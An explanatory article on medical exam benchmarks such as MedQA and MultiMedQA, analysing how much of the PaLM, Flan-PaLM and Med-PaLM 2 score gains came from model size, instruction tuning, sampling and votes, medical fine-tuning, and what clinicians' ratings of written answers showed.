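# Fine-tuning and prompting language models for medical exam benchmarks: what the score gains measure

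## What are medical question-answering benchmarks, and how is a score produced?

Between 2022 and 2026, the best score by a generative language model on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, rose from about 50% to above 97%. Whether the higher scores also reflect gains in safe clinical performance depends a good deal on the questions and on how researchers turn a model's output into a percentage.

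A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A generative model writes by predicting one token after another. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which researchers use to score and compare models. Exam questions make convenient benchmarks because medical educators have already written them and settled the answers, and a computer can mark thousands of them in minutes.

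### The seven datasets of MultiMedQA

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) introduced MultiMedQA, a suite built at Google from six existing datasets and a new one. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) still described it as the most commonly reported medical benchmark.

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Form of the answer | Questions available for testing |
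|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English part) | Practice material for the US licensing exam | One of four options | 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate entrance exams | One of four options | 4,183 |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of research papers | Yes, no or maybe | 500 |
| MMLU, six topics | Exam questions found online | One of four options | 1,089 |
| LiveQA | Questions sent to the US National Library of Medicine | Written answer | 104 |
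| MedicationQA | Consumers' questions about drugs | Written answer | 674 |
| HealthSearchQA | Common search-engine queries | Written answer | 3,375 |

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built MedQA from real and mock exam questions that were publicly available online. The English part has 12,723 questions, split at random into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for the final test. To comply with fair-use law, they shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option from each question, which left four. Of 100 sampled questions, 98 described a patient and asked for a diagnosis, a treatment, a mechanism or the like, and the other two asked only for a fact.

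Papers often loosely call these "USMLE questions", after the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) work for the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), one of the exam's two sponsors. In *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, they point out that MedQA contains some official sample items, but that the vast majority of its questions came from test-preparation sites. The live exam is secure, and outside researchers cannot access it. USMLE (2023) likewise stated that the MedQA material came from a third party with no connection to the exam.

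*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 questions from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests for those exams. The questions average about 13 tokens, compared with 117 in MedQA, and most test recall, such as which ultrasound finding has the highest association with an abnormal chromosome number. The strongest human candidates average about 90%. The answers to the 6,150 test questions are not public, so researchers usually report scores on the 4,183 development questions.

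PubMedQA is closer to reading comprehension. The model gets an abstract and a question about it, such as whether a certain kind of endoscopy is effective and safe in a community hospital, and must answer yes, no or maybe. A single human rater scores 78.0%, which suggests a ceiling well below 100%. MMLU is a general benchmark of 57 subjects, from which Singhal and colleagues took anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology. Its questions are uneven in quality, and one college-medicine item asks for the main factors that determine success in sport.

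The three consumer sets contain questions such as "Is blood in phlegm serious?" that need a written reply, so they can't be scored by matching a letter. LiveQA and MedicationQA include reference answers, but Singhal and colleagues did not use them because many came from librarians or automated tools. Instead, they had clinicians rate the models' replies. A headline percentage for a medical model nearly always refers to the multiple-choice sets, usually MedQA.

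### One question, from prompt to mark

One MedQA item describes a 65-year-old man with stiff limbs, slow movements, a shuffling gait and a tremor that grows at rest. An antiviral drug relieves his symptoms, and the test-taker must identify it from five options (before the deletion): amantadine, ribavirin, acyclovir, levodopa and zidovudine. The man has Parkinson's disease, and the keyed answer is amantadine. Levodopa is a tempting wrong answer because doctors use it for Parkinson's, but it is not an antiviral.

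Singhal and colleagues gave such items to Flan-PaLM, which Google made from PaLM. PaLM is a base model, a general model that can be adapted into specialised versions. It has 540 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions, and was trained on 780 billion tokens of web pages, books, code and conversation. Given only the Parkinson's question, a base model continues with whatever text looks likely to come next, which might be an answer or another exam question.

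Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer could take MedQA's 10,178 training questions, each with its correct letter, and adjust the weights until the model assigns a higher probability to the right letter. Instruction tuning, which turned PaLM into Flan-PaLM, is fine-tuning on many different tasks phrased as instructions, most of which may have nothing to do with medicine. An instruction-tuned model tends to respond to "which of the following drugs was most likely prescribed" by answering it.

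Prompting changes a model's input but not its weights. In few-shot prompting, the input contains a few solved examples before the real question. A zero-shot prompt has no examples. The 5-shot MedQA prompt opens with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, then gives five solved questions, each ending in a letter in brackets, and then the new question in the same layout. The five examples can hardly teach the model much medicine, but they make it likely to continue with a bracketed letter.

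Chain-of-thought prompting adds an explanation before the letter in each solved example, so that the model also writes out reasoning before it answers. On the Parkinson's item, Flan-PaLM wrote that amantadine is an antiviral used for Parkinson's symptoms, that levodopa treats the disease but is not an antiviral, and that the remaining drugs have no role in Parkinson's. It then answered A. The explanations in the MedQA prompt all begin with a statement about consulting Wikipedia, although the method includes no look-up. For self-consistency, the researchers sampled 11 chains of thought per question and took the most common letter.

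A script compares the final letter in the model's response with the answer key and gives one point for a match and none otherwise. The explanation isn't marked, so a lucky guess counts as much as sound reasoning. The score is the number of points divided by the number of questions, 1,273. Flan-PaLM's best result, 67.6%, means about 860 right answers.

Researchers extract the answer letter in different ways. Griot and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the four options and took the highest, without having the model write a reply. When a model does write freely, researchers must decide how to score replies that name two options or none, and this choice can change the score substantially. Yaneva and colleagues describe an earlier study of ChatGPT on 93 official sample items from Step 1, the first part of the licensing exam. ChatGPT scored 55.1% when unclear replies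 were left out and 36.1% when they were counted as wrong, as the real exam counts a missing answer. In their own test, Yaneva and colleagues asked ChatGPT each of 377 sample items three times, and it was right on some tries and wrong on others for 76 of them, or a fifth.

### What 25% and 60% mean

Random guessing scores 25% on average on four-option questions, so the baseline is 25%, not zero. The best system Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 scored 36.7%, barely above the 36.1% scored by a keyword search through textbooks.

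Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Its expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4},$$

and a score of 67.6% then corresponds to a $k$ of about 57%. Real models are not this tidy. With five options the same $k$ would give 65.4%, while Flan-PaLM in fact got 62.0% on the five-option version. One plausible reason is that the deleted option was sometimes the very one that the model would have picked.

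The other reference point is the passing score. According to USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts*, examinees typically need to answer about 60% of the multiple-choice items correctly to pass, though the exact share varies across the exam's three parts and across forms of the test. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) call 60% the "commonly quoted passmark" and name Flan-PaLM as the first model to exceed it on MedQA.

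Yaneva and colleagues seem right to object to applying the 60% figure to MedQA. The examiners do not define the pass standard as a percentage. They build every form of the exam to the same specification and then adjust the scores statistically, so that an easier form gives nobody an advantage. Nobody has done this for MedQA, whose questions may be harder or easier than the real ones. MedQA also omits parts of the exam that are not text, which according to USMLE include pictures, heart sounds and computer-based simulations of clinical skills. Even for people, 60% is a low bar, since first-time examinees from accredited US medical schools score on average about two standard deviations above the passing standard.

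There is a more basic difficulty, which would remain if the questions were identical. The pass mark is for people who are in the middle of a clinical training. The exam has three parts, called Steps, and the brochure that USMLE (2024) publishes for students sets out when they come:

- Students take Step 1, on the basic sciences, in the second year of medical school.
- Step 2 Clinical Knowledge follows in the third or fourth year and covers what a doctor needs to know to treat patients under supervision.
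- Step 3 comes after the start of residency, the period of supervised hospital work that follows medical school, and covers unsupervised practice.

To get a licence, a candidate must pass the Steps and also complete medical school and residency, where senior doctors watch how they take a history, examine a patient and notice that something is wrong. The exam can leave those abilities out because the senior doctors check them. Nobody has checked them in a model, so a score above 60% is evidence only about the written part.

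The same brochure cites NBME research in which doctors with better exam results had patients with better outcomes. This supports using exam questions as a measure, although the evidence comes from the exam's own sponsors. But the doctors in that comparison had all been through the supervised training too, so the correlation may not hold for a program trained only on text about patients.

### How exact a score is

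Even taken purely as a measure of question answering, a MedQA score has a margin of error. The 1,273 test questions are a sample from all the questions of this kind that someone could have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different result. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and 1.96 times that figure, in either direction, gives the usual 95% interval. At 67.6% the standard error is 1.31 percentage points, so the interval reaches about 2.6 points either way, from 65.0% to 70.2%. At 97.4% it reaches only 0.9 points either way, because $p(1-p)$ shrinks as $p$ approaches 1.

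Many published gaps are smaller than this. In 2023 Singhal and colleagues reported 86.5% for Google's Med-PaLM 2 and listed 86.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4-base. The difference is five questions, and the interval around each score is plus or minus 1.9 points. Because both models answered the same questions, a fairer test would compare them only on the questions where they disagreed, but that requires item-by-item results, which papers do not always publish. The margins are very wide on the smaller sets. The medical genetics set in MMLU has 100 questions, so a model that scores 70% on it could easily score 61% or 79% on another 100.

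The interval reflects only chance variation in which questions were included in the test. Errors in the answer key, or test questions in the model's training data, can also shift the score, and the formula doesn't account for them.

A gain looks larger when reported as a percentage cut in errors than as points of accuracy. During 2023 the best MedQA score rose from 86.5% to 90.2%, a gain of 3.7 points. The error rate fell from 13.5% to 9.8%, or from about 172 wrong answers to 125, which is 27% fewer errors. Error rate is probably the more natural measure for anyone who worries about wrong answers, and it keeps progress visible near the top of the scale, where accuracy has little room to rise. But it can also make a small gain look large. A model at 97.4% gets about 33 questions wrong, so cutting its errors by another 27% would mean nine more right answers, a gain of 0.7 points, which is less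 than the sampling error.

Neither figure reflects what kind of mistake the model made. One MedQA item asks what to do first for a man who arrives at the emergency room with neck pain after a car crash (immobilise his neck). Another asks which neurotransmitter an anaesthetic blocks. A wrong answer to either lowers the model's score by the same amount, 1/1,273.

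## What raised the PaLM models' scores on licensing-exam questions?

When Flan-PaLM appeared in December 2022, the best earlier score on MedQA's four-option questions was 50.3%. It belonged to PubMedGPT, a model with 2.7 billion weights that had learned only from biomedical abstracts and papers. Singhal and colleagues reported 67.6% for Flan-PaLM, which is 17.3 points more. They also published the scores of several simpler set-ups, so we can follow the rise step by step. (In the table, 540B means 540 billion weights.)

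| Model | Prompting | MedQA score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedGPT | Its developers' own method | 50.3% | |
| PaLM 540B | Five solved examples | 58.9% | +8.6 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Five solved examples | 60.3% | +1.4 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Five examples with chains of thought | 60.3% | 0 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Self-consistency over 11 samples | 67.6% | +7.3 |

About half of the gain came from PaLM, a general model with no tuning for medicine or for following instructions. Most of the rest came from asking each question 11 times and taking the most common answer. Instruction tuning added 1.4 points, or 18 questions, which is less than the margin of error on either score.

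The 67.6% is Flan-PaLM's score, and Flan-PaLM had no separate stage of medical tuning. The same paper introduced Med-PaLM, a medical version meant to give better written answers to consumers' questions. Singhal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Med-PaLM was the first model to pass, with 67.2%, but that figure comes from a side experiment with instruction prompt tuning, a method that leaves the model's weights fixed and learns a short string of numerical vectors to place before the written prompt. The researchers trained these vectors on MedQA and the other multiple-choice sets, using worked examples by five clinicians, and the result was five questions worse than plain Flan-PaLM. When they repeated the MedQA test four times with their best model, the variance was 0.078, which is a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The gap of 0.4 points is therefore close to noise, and this light form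 of medical tuning had no measurable effect on the exam score.

### Model size

PaLM comes in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, and Google put each of them through the same training text exactly once. Differences between their scores should therefore come from the size of the model (and the extra computation that a bigger one takes) and not from different training text. Here are the few-shot scores on three test sets, with and without instruction tuning:

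| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 25.7% | 26.7% | 34.0% |
| PaLM 62B | 40.9% | 43.4% | 57.8% |
| PaLM 540B | 58.9% | 54.5% | 55.0% |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 35.4% | 34.5% | 67.6% |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 46.1% | 46.2% | 77.2% |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 60.3% | 56.5% | 79.0% |

The smallest PaLM model scored about as well on MedQA as random guessing would. After the previous section's correction for guessing, the share of questions answered correctly rises from 1% for the smallest model to 21% for the middle one and 45% for the largest. Each model has about eight times as many weights as the next smaller one. The second increase in size raised the uncorrected score more than the first (18.0 points against 15.2), so the gains showed no sign of levelling off in this range.

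PubMedGPT, a medical model with 2.7 billion weights, beat the 62-billion-weight versions of both PaLM and Flan-PaLM, so scale was not the only way to raise a score. GPT-Neo, a general model the same size as PubMedGPT, scored 33.3%, which suggests that medical training may have added about 17 points to a small model's score. Galactica, a science model with 120 billion weights, scored only 44.4%. These figures come from different groups using different methods, so I would rely only on the large gaps between them. They suggest that a small specialised model can match a general one many times its size, but that a large enough general model will still beat it. PaLM 540B, which has 200 times as many weights as PubMedGPT, scored 8.6 points higher.

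PaLM 540B had some medical knowledge. Singhal and colleagues think its training text may have contained a lot of high-quality medical material.

### Instruction tuning and the answer format

Instruction tuning raised the smallest model's MedQA score by 9.7 points, the middle one's by 5.2 and the largest one's by 1.4. MedMCQA shows the same pattern, with gains of 7.8, 2.8 and 2.0 points. Plausibly, the small PaLM already had medical knowledge that its answers didn't reflect before tuning. Five solved examples may be enough for a very large model to choose a lettered answer based on the question's content, while a small one needs training to do it. If tuning had mainly added medical facts, the largest model would probably have gained more.

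An experiment on a different model shows how much the layout of a question can matter. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) studied the training data behind Flan-PaLM, a mixture of more than 1,800 tasks. The researchers used it to tune T5, an older Google model, in a version with 3 billion weights. They then tuned T5 again without the training prompts that contained solved examples. On MMLU, which they had kept out of the training data, the few-shot score fell from 52.4% to 38.7%, while the zero-shot score fell from 50.3% to 47.3%. The few-shot drop of nearly 14 points presumably came from the lack of training on prompts laid out like those in the test, rather than from a large loss of knowledge about MMLU's 57 school and university subjects. T5 is much smaller than PaLM 540B, so the effect won't be the same size in PaLM, but it fits the pattern of small models gaining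 most.

On five of the six medical topics in MMLU, instruction tuning raised the largest PaLM's score by between 0 and 2 points. On the sixth, professional medicine, the score rose from 75.0% to 83.8%, or 24 more correct answers out of 272 questions. The question sets are small, and there is no obvious explanation for the larger gain.

Instruction tuning helped far more on PubMedQA. It raised the largest model's score from 55.0% to 79.0%, a gain of 120 questions out of 500, and doubled the smallest model's score. The same tuning gained only 18 questions out of 1,273 on MedQA, so it is very unlikely to have taught Flan-PaLM enough medicine to explain the PubMedQA gain. More likely, PaLM was bad at choosing between yes, no and maybe, and tuning fixed this.

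The untuned PaLM models' PubMedQA scores look like those of a model that is failing at the format. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that always giving the most common answer scores 55.2%. PaLM 540B did no better than that. It also scored slightly lower than PaLM 62B, although it beat the smaller model by 18 points on MedQA. Flan-PaLM 8B beat PaLM 540B by 12.6 points on PubMedQA but trailed it by 23.5 on MedQA. If PubMedQA mainly measured medical knowledge, the models would not rank in that order. Settling whether format is the problem would require knowing how often PaLM answered yes, and the published tables give only total scores.

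Learning the answer format can't fully explain the rise from 55% to 79% on PubMedQA either, because the model still has to read the abstract to answer correctly. Presumably PaLM could already do much of that reading. GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 from before OpenAI turned it into an assistant, later scored 80.4% on PubMedQA when prompted only with solved examples. So a strong enough model can learn the format without instruction tuning, but PaLM apparently could not.

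### Did the Flan mixture contain medical questions?

Flan-PaLM's score on PubMedQA may also have jumped because the model had been trained on that dataset. Longpre and colleagues list Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of tasks from many existing datasets, among the main parts of the Flan mixture. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) describes 1,616 tasks, too many for the paper to list in full. Each task's name combines a number, the source dataset and the kind of task, as in "task1344_rte_textual_entailment". Lots of LoRAs' *task846_pubmedqa_classification*, a dataset on Hugging Face, follows the same pattern.

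So the Flan mixture probably did include PubMedQA material, but this doesn't show that the 79.0% is inflated. The Hugging Face dataset has 6,500 rows, while PubMedQA has only 1,000 questions with expert answers (500 of them for testing). The other rows must come from elsewhere, most likely PubMedQA's 61,200 unlabelled or 211,300 artificially generated items. We also can't tell from the name what the model had to classify. I suspect Flan-PaLM was trained on questions of this type, and perhaps on this very answer format, which would be enough to explain a good part of the gain even if no test question was among them.

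Singhal and colleagues offered a similar explanation in 2023, when their next model scored a disappointing 75.0% on PubMedQA. They thought the score was probably low because their fine-tuning data included nothing from that dataset. But the same model scored 79.2% with a plain few-shot prompt, so fine-tuning on PubMedQA can't be necessary for a score in that range.

There is less evidence about the other sets. Longpre and colleagues deliberately held out MMLU. A copy of the Flan data on Hugging Face contains at least one other biomedical task, in which the model must pick out the name of a gene or protein from a sentence. Another task in the mixture is to identify the subject area of health-related exam questions, such as pharmacology or nursing. Flan-PaLM's instruction tuning therefore included some medical material, though a few such tasks among more than 1,800 do not amount to medical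 training.

### Chain of thought and the vote

Chain-of-thought prompting did not raise Flan-PaLM's scores on medical questions. Singhal and colleagues had expected it to help with multi-step questions because it had produced large gains on mathematics problems. Flan-PaLM scored 60.3% on MedQA with and without it, while the score fell from 56.5% to 53.6% on MedMCQA and from 79.0% to 77.2% on PubMedQA. One possible reason is that many exam questions depend on a single fact, and a model that lacks the fact can't produce it by writing more. A longer answer also has more places for a mistake, and the model tends to build on a wrong statement once it has written one.

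The chains helped once the model generated many of them for each question. Self-consistency uses temperature sampling, in which the model draws each next token at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often, so the same prompt gives a different chain each time. On MedQA, taking a vote over 11 chains raised the score from 60.3% to 67.6%, or by 93 questions, without changing the model's weights or medical knowledge.

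Taking the most common answer among several samples from one model corrects its random errors but reinforces its consistent ones. Suppose a single reasoning chain ends in the right letter half of the time and is otherwise spread evenly over the three wrong letters. With 11 samples, the right letter wins the vote about 83% of the time (breaking ties at random), because the wrong votes are split three ways. But if the model gives one tempting wrong answer half of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, voting lowers the expected score, because the tempting answer usually wins. With very many samples, the score approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one.

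The gain on MedQA therefore shows that Flan-PaLM could produce many correct answers that it did not give reliably. Repeated sampling is a legitimate way to raise the score, since a doctor who thinks a case through several times may also catch slips. But the 67.6% score comes from running the model 11 times per question, while a patient who asks it once gets one sample.

Voting was less useful on the other benchmarks. On MedMCQA it raised the score to 57.6%, 4.0 points above a single chain but only 1.1 above the plain few-shot prompt. It beat the few-shot prompt on five of the six MMLU topics, by up to 6.7 points in anatomy. On PubMedQA it lowered the score again, to 75.2%, which is 19 fewer correct answers out of 500 than with the few-shot prompt. That difference might be chance, but Google's next model, Med-PaLM 2, had a similar drop, from 79.2% to 74.0%.

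A later test suggests that the chains of thought lowered the PubMedQA score and that the vote did not. Singhal and colleagues tried other PubMedQA prompts for Med-PaLM 2 on the development questions and chose one with rewritten instructions, three randomly chosen examples and no chain of thought. One run with this prompt scored 79.8%, and a vote over 11 runs scored 81.8%. There may be little left to gain on this set, as the nine highest entries on PubMedQA's leaderboard score between 79.0% and 82.0%. These scores are close to the 78.0% of a single human rater and perhaps near the limit set by noisy labels.

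The step-by-step table doesn't show how the steps depend on each other. The Flan mixture contains chain-of-thought examples. When Longpre and colleagues left these out in T5 experiments, the average few-shot score on a group of reasoning tasks fell from 34.1% to 24.6%. Instruction tuning may therefore have improved Flan-PaLM's chains of thought and increased the gain from voting. Singhal and colleagues give no voting result for plain PaLM. If voting would have raised its score by less than the 7.3 points Flan-PaLM gained, then part of that gain came from instruction tuning, in addition to the 1.4 points listed for it in the table.

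### Withholding answers when the samples disagree

The vote count is also a rough measure of confidence. If 40 of 41 chains end in the same letter, the answer is probably more reliable than if 15 do. Singhal and colleagues tested this with selective prediction, in which the system may decline to answer. They sampled 41 chains for each MedQA question and withheld the answer if the winning letter had too few votes. As they required more votes, accuracy on the remaining questions rose. When the system withheld the 45% of answers on which its samples agreed least, it got 82.5% of the others right.

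The system answered about 700 of the 1,273 questions and got about 578 right and 122 wrong. If its accuracy on the full set was still 67.6% (the paper gives this figure for 11 samples, and 41 may give a slightly different one), the withheld group contained about 283 right answers and 290 wrong ones. The filter would then have removed around 70% of the errors, along with a third of the right answers.

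For a clinic this could be a reasonable trade, because a doctor can take over the withheld cases. The 122 remaining errors are a bigger worry. More than one in six of the answers that passed the filter were wrong, and agreement among the samples was high on these too, so a vote can't remove the errors and asking the model again would not reveal them. Singhal and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. It also rests on exam questions, which always have one keyed answer, and I would not assume that filtering by agreement works as well on a real case where important information is missing.

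### Med-PaLM 2: a new base model and training on exam questions

Google announced Med-PaLM 2 on March 14, 2023, three months after Flan-PaLM's results. Singhal and colleagues changed three things at once. They replaced PaLM with the newer base model PaLM 2, fine-tuned it on medical questions, and added a prompting method called ensemble refinement.

The fine-tuning data came from the training portions of five of the MultiMedQA sets:

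| Dataset | Training examples | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 10,178 | 37.5% |
| MedMCQA | 182,822 | 37.5% |
| HealthSearchQA | 45 | 17.6% |
| LiveQA | 10 | 3.9% |
| MedicationQA | 9 | 3.5% |

Three quarters of the mixture therefore consists of multiple-choice exam questions with their answers. Each set's share determines how often training draws on it, regardless of the set's size, so each MedQA question comes up about 18 times as often as each MedMCQA question. The remaining quarter consists of the 64 consumer examples with written answers, each of which comes up far more often still. The researchers chose these proportions by trial.

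The 1,273 test questions were not in the fine-tuning set, and training on one part of a dataset and testing on another is standard practice in machine learning. But MedQA's training and test questions come from the same sources and were split at random, so they share a style, including the length of the case descriptions, which details matter, and the kinds of wrong options the writers prefer. A model fine-tuned on the 10,178 training questions can learn both medicine and how these questions usually work, so a higher score than Flan-PaLM's could reflect either or both.

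With five solved examples in the prompt, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% on MedQA. Self-consistency over 11 chains of thought raised this to 83.7%, and ensemble refinement raised it to 85.4%. A separate version that the researchers tuned only on MedQA scored highest, at 86.5%.

Voting worked about as well for Med-PaLM 2 as for Flan-PaLM. It removed 20% of the errors left by the few-shot prompt for Med-PaLM 2 and 18% for Flan-PaLM. The gain in points was smaller for Med-PaLM 2 (4.0, compared with 7.3) because it had fewer errors to correct.

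### How ensemble refinement works

Self-consistency uses only the last letter of each chain and throws the reasoning away. If four chains contain a good argument and five contain the same slip, the slip wins. Ensemble refinement feeds the reasoning back to the model before the final vote. The steps are:

1. Give the model the question with a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt and sample 11 explanations, each ending in an answer.
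2. Build a new input from the original prompt, the question and all 11 explanations, and ask for a refined explanation and answer.
3. Sample this second stage 33 times.
4. Return the most common of the 33 answers.

The example below uses the Parkinson's question from the previous section, with invented vote counts. The right answer is amantadine, which is an antiviral, and the tempting wrong answer is levodopa, which is not.

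| Answer | First stage, 11 samples | Second stage, 33 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Levodopa | 5 | 9 |
| Amantadine | 4 | 21 |
| Acyclovir | 2 | 3 |

Suppose that the five levodopa chains mention only the Parkinson's symptoms and the two acyclovir chains only the word "antiviral". The four amantadine chains mention both and include the fact that levodopa is not an antiviral. Self-consistency counts the votes in the first column and wrongly returns levodopa. Ensemble refinement includes all 11 explanations in the model's input when it answers again. Most second-stage samples then use the fact that levodopa is not an antiviral, and amantadine wins with 21 votes.

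A wrong explanation that reads well might also lead the second stage to reject a correct majority answer, since nothing in the procedure checks the arguments against a textbook. Something like this may have happened on MMLU's professional medicine questions, where the score fell from 95.2% with a plain prompt to 93.4% with self-consistency and 92.3% with ensemble refinement. But that set has only 272 questions, and ensemble refinement scored higher than self-consistency on the other eight multiple-choice sets, usually by one to three points.

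The comparison isn't quite fair to self-consistency, which got 11 samples per question while ensemble refinement got 44. Singhal and colleagues do not report self-consistency with 44 samples, so some of the 1.7-point difference on MedQA (22 questions) might come from the extra votes. The 33 samples in the second stage also take a much longer input, since each includes the 11 explanations from the first. Because the method needs so much computation, they used it only for multiple-choice questions. In principle, it has the advantage that it could also combine several drafts of a written answer, where there are no letters to count. Other ways of combining samples came later in 2023, including Microsoft's Medprompt, which needed no medical fine-tuning.

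### Was it the base model or the medical tuning?

To compare the two generations fairly, it is best to leave the voting out. With five solved examples and one answer per question, Flan-PaLM scored 60.3% and Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7%, so the error rate fell by about half. The difference of 19.4 points is due to the new base model and the medical fine-tuning together. Let $x$ be the score that PaLM 2 would get with the same prompt and no medical fine-tuning. Then

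$$19.4 = (x - 60.3) + (79.7 - x),$$

where the first bracket is the contribution of the base model and the second that of the fine-tuning. If $x$ were 65, fine-tuning would account for 14.7 points, and if $x$ were 78, for only 1.7. Singhal and colleagues give no value for $x$, and without one the split is unknown. The test would have been cheap for Google to run, since it needs no training at all.

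OpenAI's results provide some indirect evidence. In April 2023, a month after Med-PaLM 2 was announced, GPT-4-base scored 86.1% on MedQA with no medical fine-tuning and a plain prompt containing five examples. Med-PaLM 2 scored 6.4 points lower with the same kind of prompt, and matched GPT-4-base only when it was tuned on MedQA alone and used its best prompting method. The MedMCQA results are even clearer. Med-PaLM 2 had trained on 182,822 questions from that dataset and scored 71.3% with five examples and 72.3% with ensemble refinement, while GPT-4-base scored 73.7% with five examples.

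In 2023, a strong general model could therefore reach the top of these tables without a medical training stage. This makes it more likely that PaLM 2 itself accounts for much of the 19.4-point gain, because it too was a newer and better general model. I don't think the GPT-4 result supports a stronger conclusion, because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size or training data, which could include a great deal of medical text or even exam questions. PaLM 2 may also have started from a lower level than GPT-4 and needed the tuning more.

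OpenAI's figures also show that later training can lower an exam score. After OpenAI trained GPT-4 to behave as an assistant, the released version scored 81.4% on MedQA, with 60 fewer correct answers than GPT-4-base. Med-PaLM 2 may show a smaller drop of the same kind. The version that Google tuned to answer consumers' questions scored 85.4%, compared with 86.5% for the version without that tuning, but the gap is only 14 questions and could be chance.

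## What did medical tuning change in the models' written answers?

Flan-PaLM passed the usual 60% mark on exam questions, but its written answers were much weaker. Clinicians judged that only 61.9% of its replies to ordinary people's health questions agreed with the scientific consensus and that 29.7% could lead to harm. Singhal and colleagues built Med-PaLM to fix this. Med-PaLM is Flan-PaLM with a small trained addition, so comparing the two mostly isolates the effect of medical tuning on written answers. The later step to Med-PaLM 2 is harder to interpret because Google also changed the base model.

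### How instruction prompt tuning works

A language model first turns each token of its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers (18,432 of them in PaLM 540B). A written prompt can only produce vectors that belong to real tokens. Prompt tuning puts extra vectors in front of the input's vectors and uses training to find useful values for them, which need not match any token. These extra vectors are called a soft prompt.

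Let $P$ be the soft prompt, a table of $p$ vectors with $e$ numbers each. Let $X$ be the vectors of the written prompt and $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ the tokens of a clinician's answer. Training looks for the $P$ that minimises

$$L(P) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid P, X, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

added up over all the examples. The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to each successive token of the clinician's answer. The model's own weights, $\theta$, stay frozen, and only $P$ changes.

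Singhal and colleagues trained 100 vectors containing 1.84 million numbers in total, about one for every 290,000 weights in the model. Instruction prompt tuning places the learned vectors before the written prompt, whereas ordinary prompt tuning uses them in place of it. The researchers used the same vectors for all three consumer datasets, with separate written instructions and examples for each. They tried several training settings and had one clinician rank the resulting answers to held-out questions, because they doubted that an automatic measure would match human judgement.

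Five clinicians in the US and UK supplied example answers for training, using questions drawn at random from HealthSearchQA, LiveQA and MedicationQA. They dropped questions for which they could not give an ideal answer, for instance because the necessary information isn't known. This left 40 examples according to the 2022 paper, but 65 according to the version published in *Nature* in 2023. The second figure fits better with the 64 examples from the same datasets that Google later used for Med-PaLM 2. Training ran for 200 steps with 32 examples per step, so each of the 65 was used about 98 times.

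### What 65 examples can teach

With that much repetition, the soft prompt could probably fit the 65 answers closely. But those answers contain very little medicine, and the researchers tested the model on other questions. An example about ear infections does not teach a model how to treat typhoid. The examples do all show how to write a good reply, including how much to write, which points to cover, how cautious to be and when to send the reader to a doctor. A model can learn this from a few dozen examples and apply it to conditions covered in its original training.

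Med-PaLM's published answers fit this account. Singhal and colleagues printed its replies on ear pain, night sweats and hepatitis A. All three go through several possibilities and end, in nearly the same words, by advising the reader to see a doctor and explaining what the doctor will do. The exam results also fit. In the *Nature* version, Singhal and colleagues compared Med-PaLM with Flan-PaLM on multiple-choice sets not used to tune Med-PaLM, and concluded that the tuning had not affected the model's clinical knowledge.

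Clinicians found evidence of correctly recalled knowledge in 95.4% of Med-PaLM's written answers, up from 76.3% for Flan-PaLM. If the tuning added almost no facts, Flan-PaLM must already have had much of this knowledge but left it out of its answers. Voting similarly drew out existing knowledge on MedQA.

### The clinicians' ratings

The evaluation used 140 questions, 100 from HealthSearchQA and 20 each from LiveQA and MedicationQA. A panel of clinicians, Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM each wrote a set of answers. A different panel of nine clinicians, from the US, the UK and India, then rated all three sets without knowing the source of each answer. One clinician rated each answer by responding to 12 questions about it. Five laypeople in India separately judged whether the answers were helpful and addressed what the person asking wanted to know.

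The clinicians rated harm by imagining that a patient or doctor acted on the answer and estimating how bad the result might be, from no harm to death. The scale comes from forms for reporting health care incidents. Singhal and colleagues warn that the scale may not be valid for this purpose and call the ratings subjective estimates.

| Share of answers that | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
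| Agree with the scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Could lead to severe harm or death | 11.0% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Leave out important content | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contain incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Are helpful, according to laypeople | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

These figures come from the *Nature* paper, except those for severe harm, which appear only in the 2022 paper. Some of the 2022 paper's other figures differ slightly, such as 5.8% for possible harm from Med-PaLM's answers and 6.5% for the clinicians'. The differences hardly matter, because one answer out of 140 is 0.7 percentage points.

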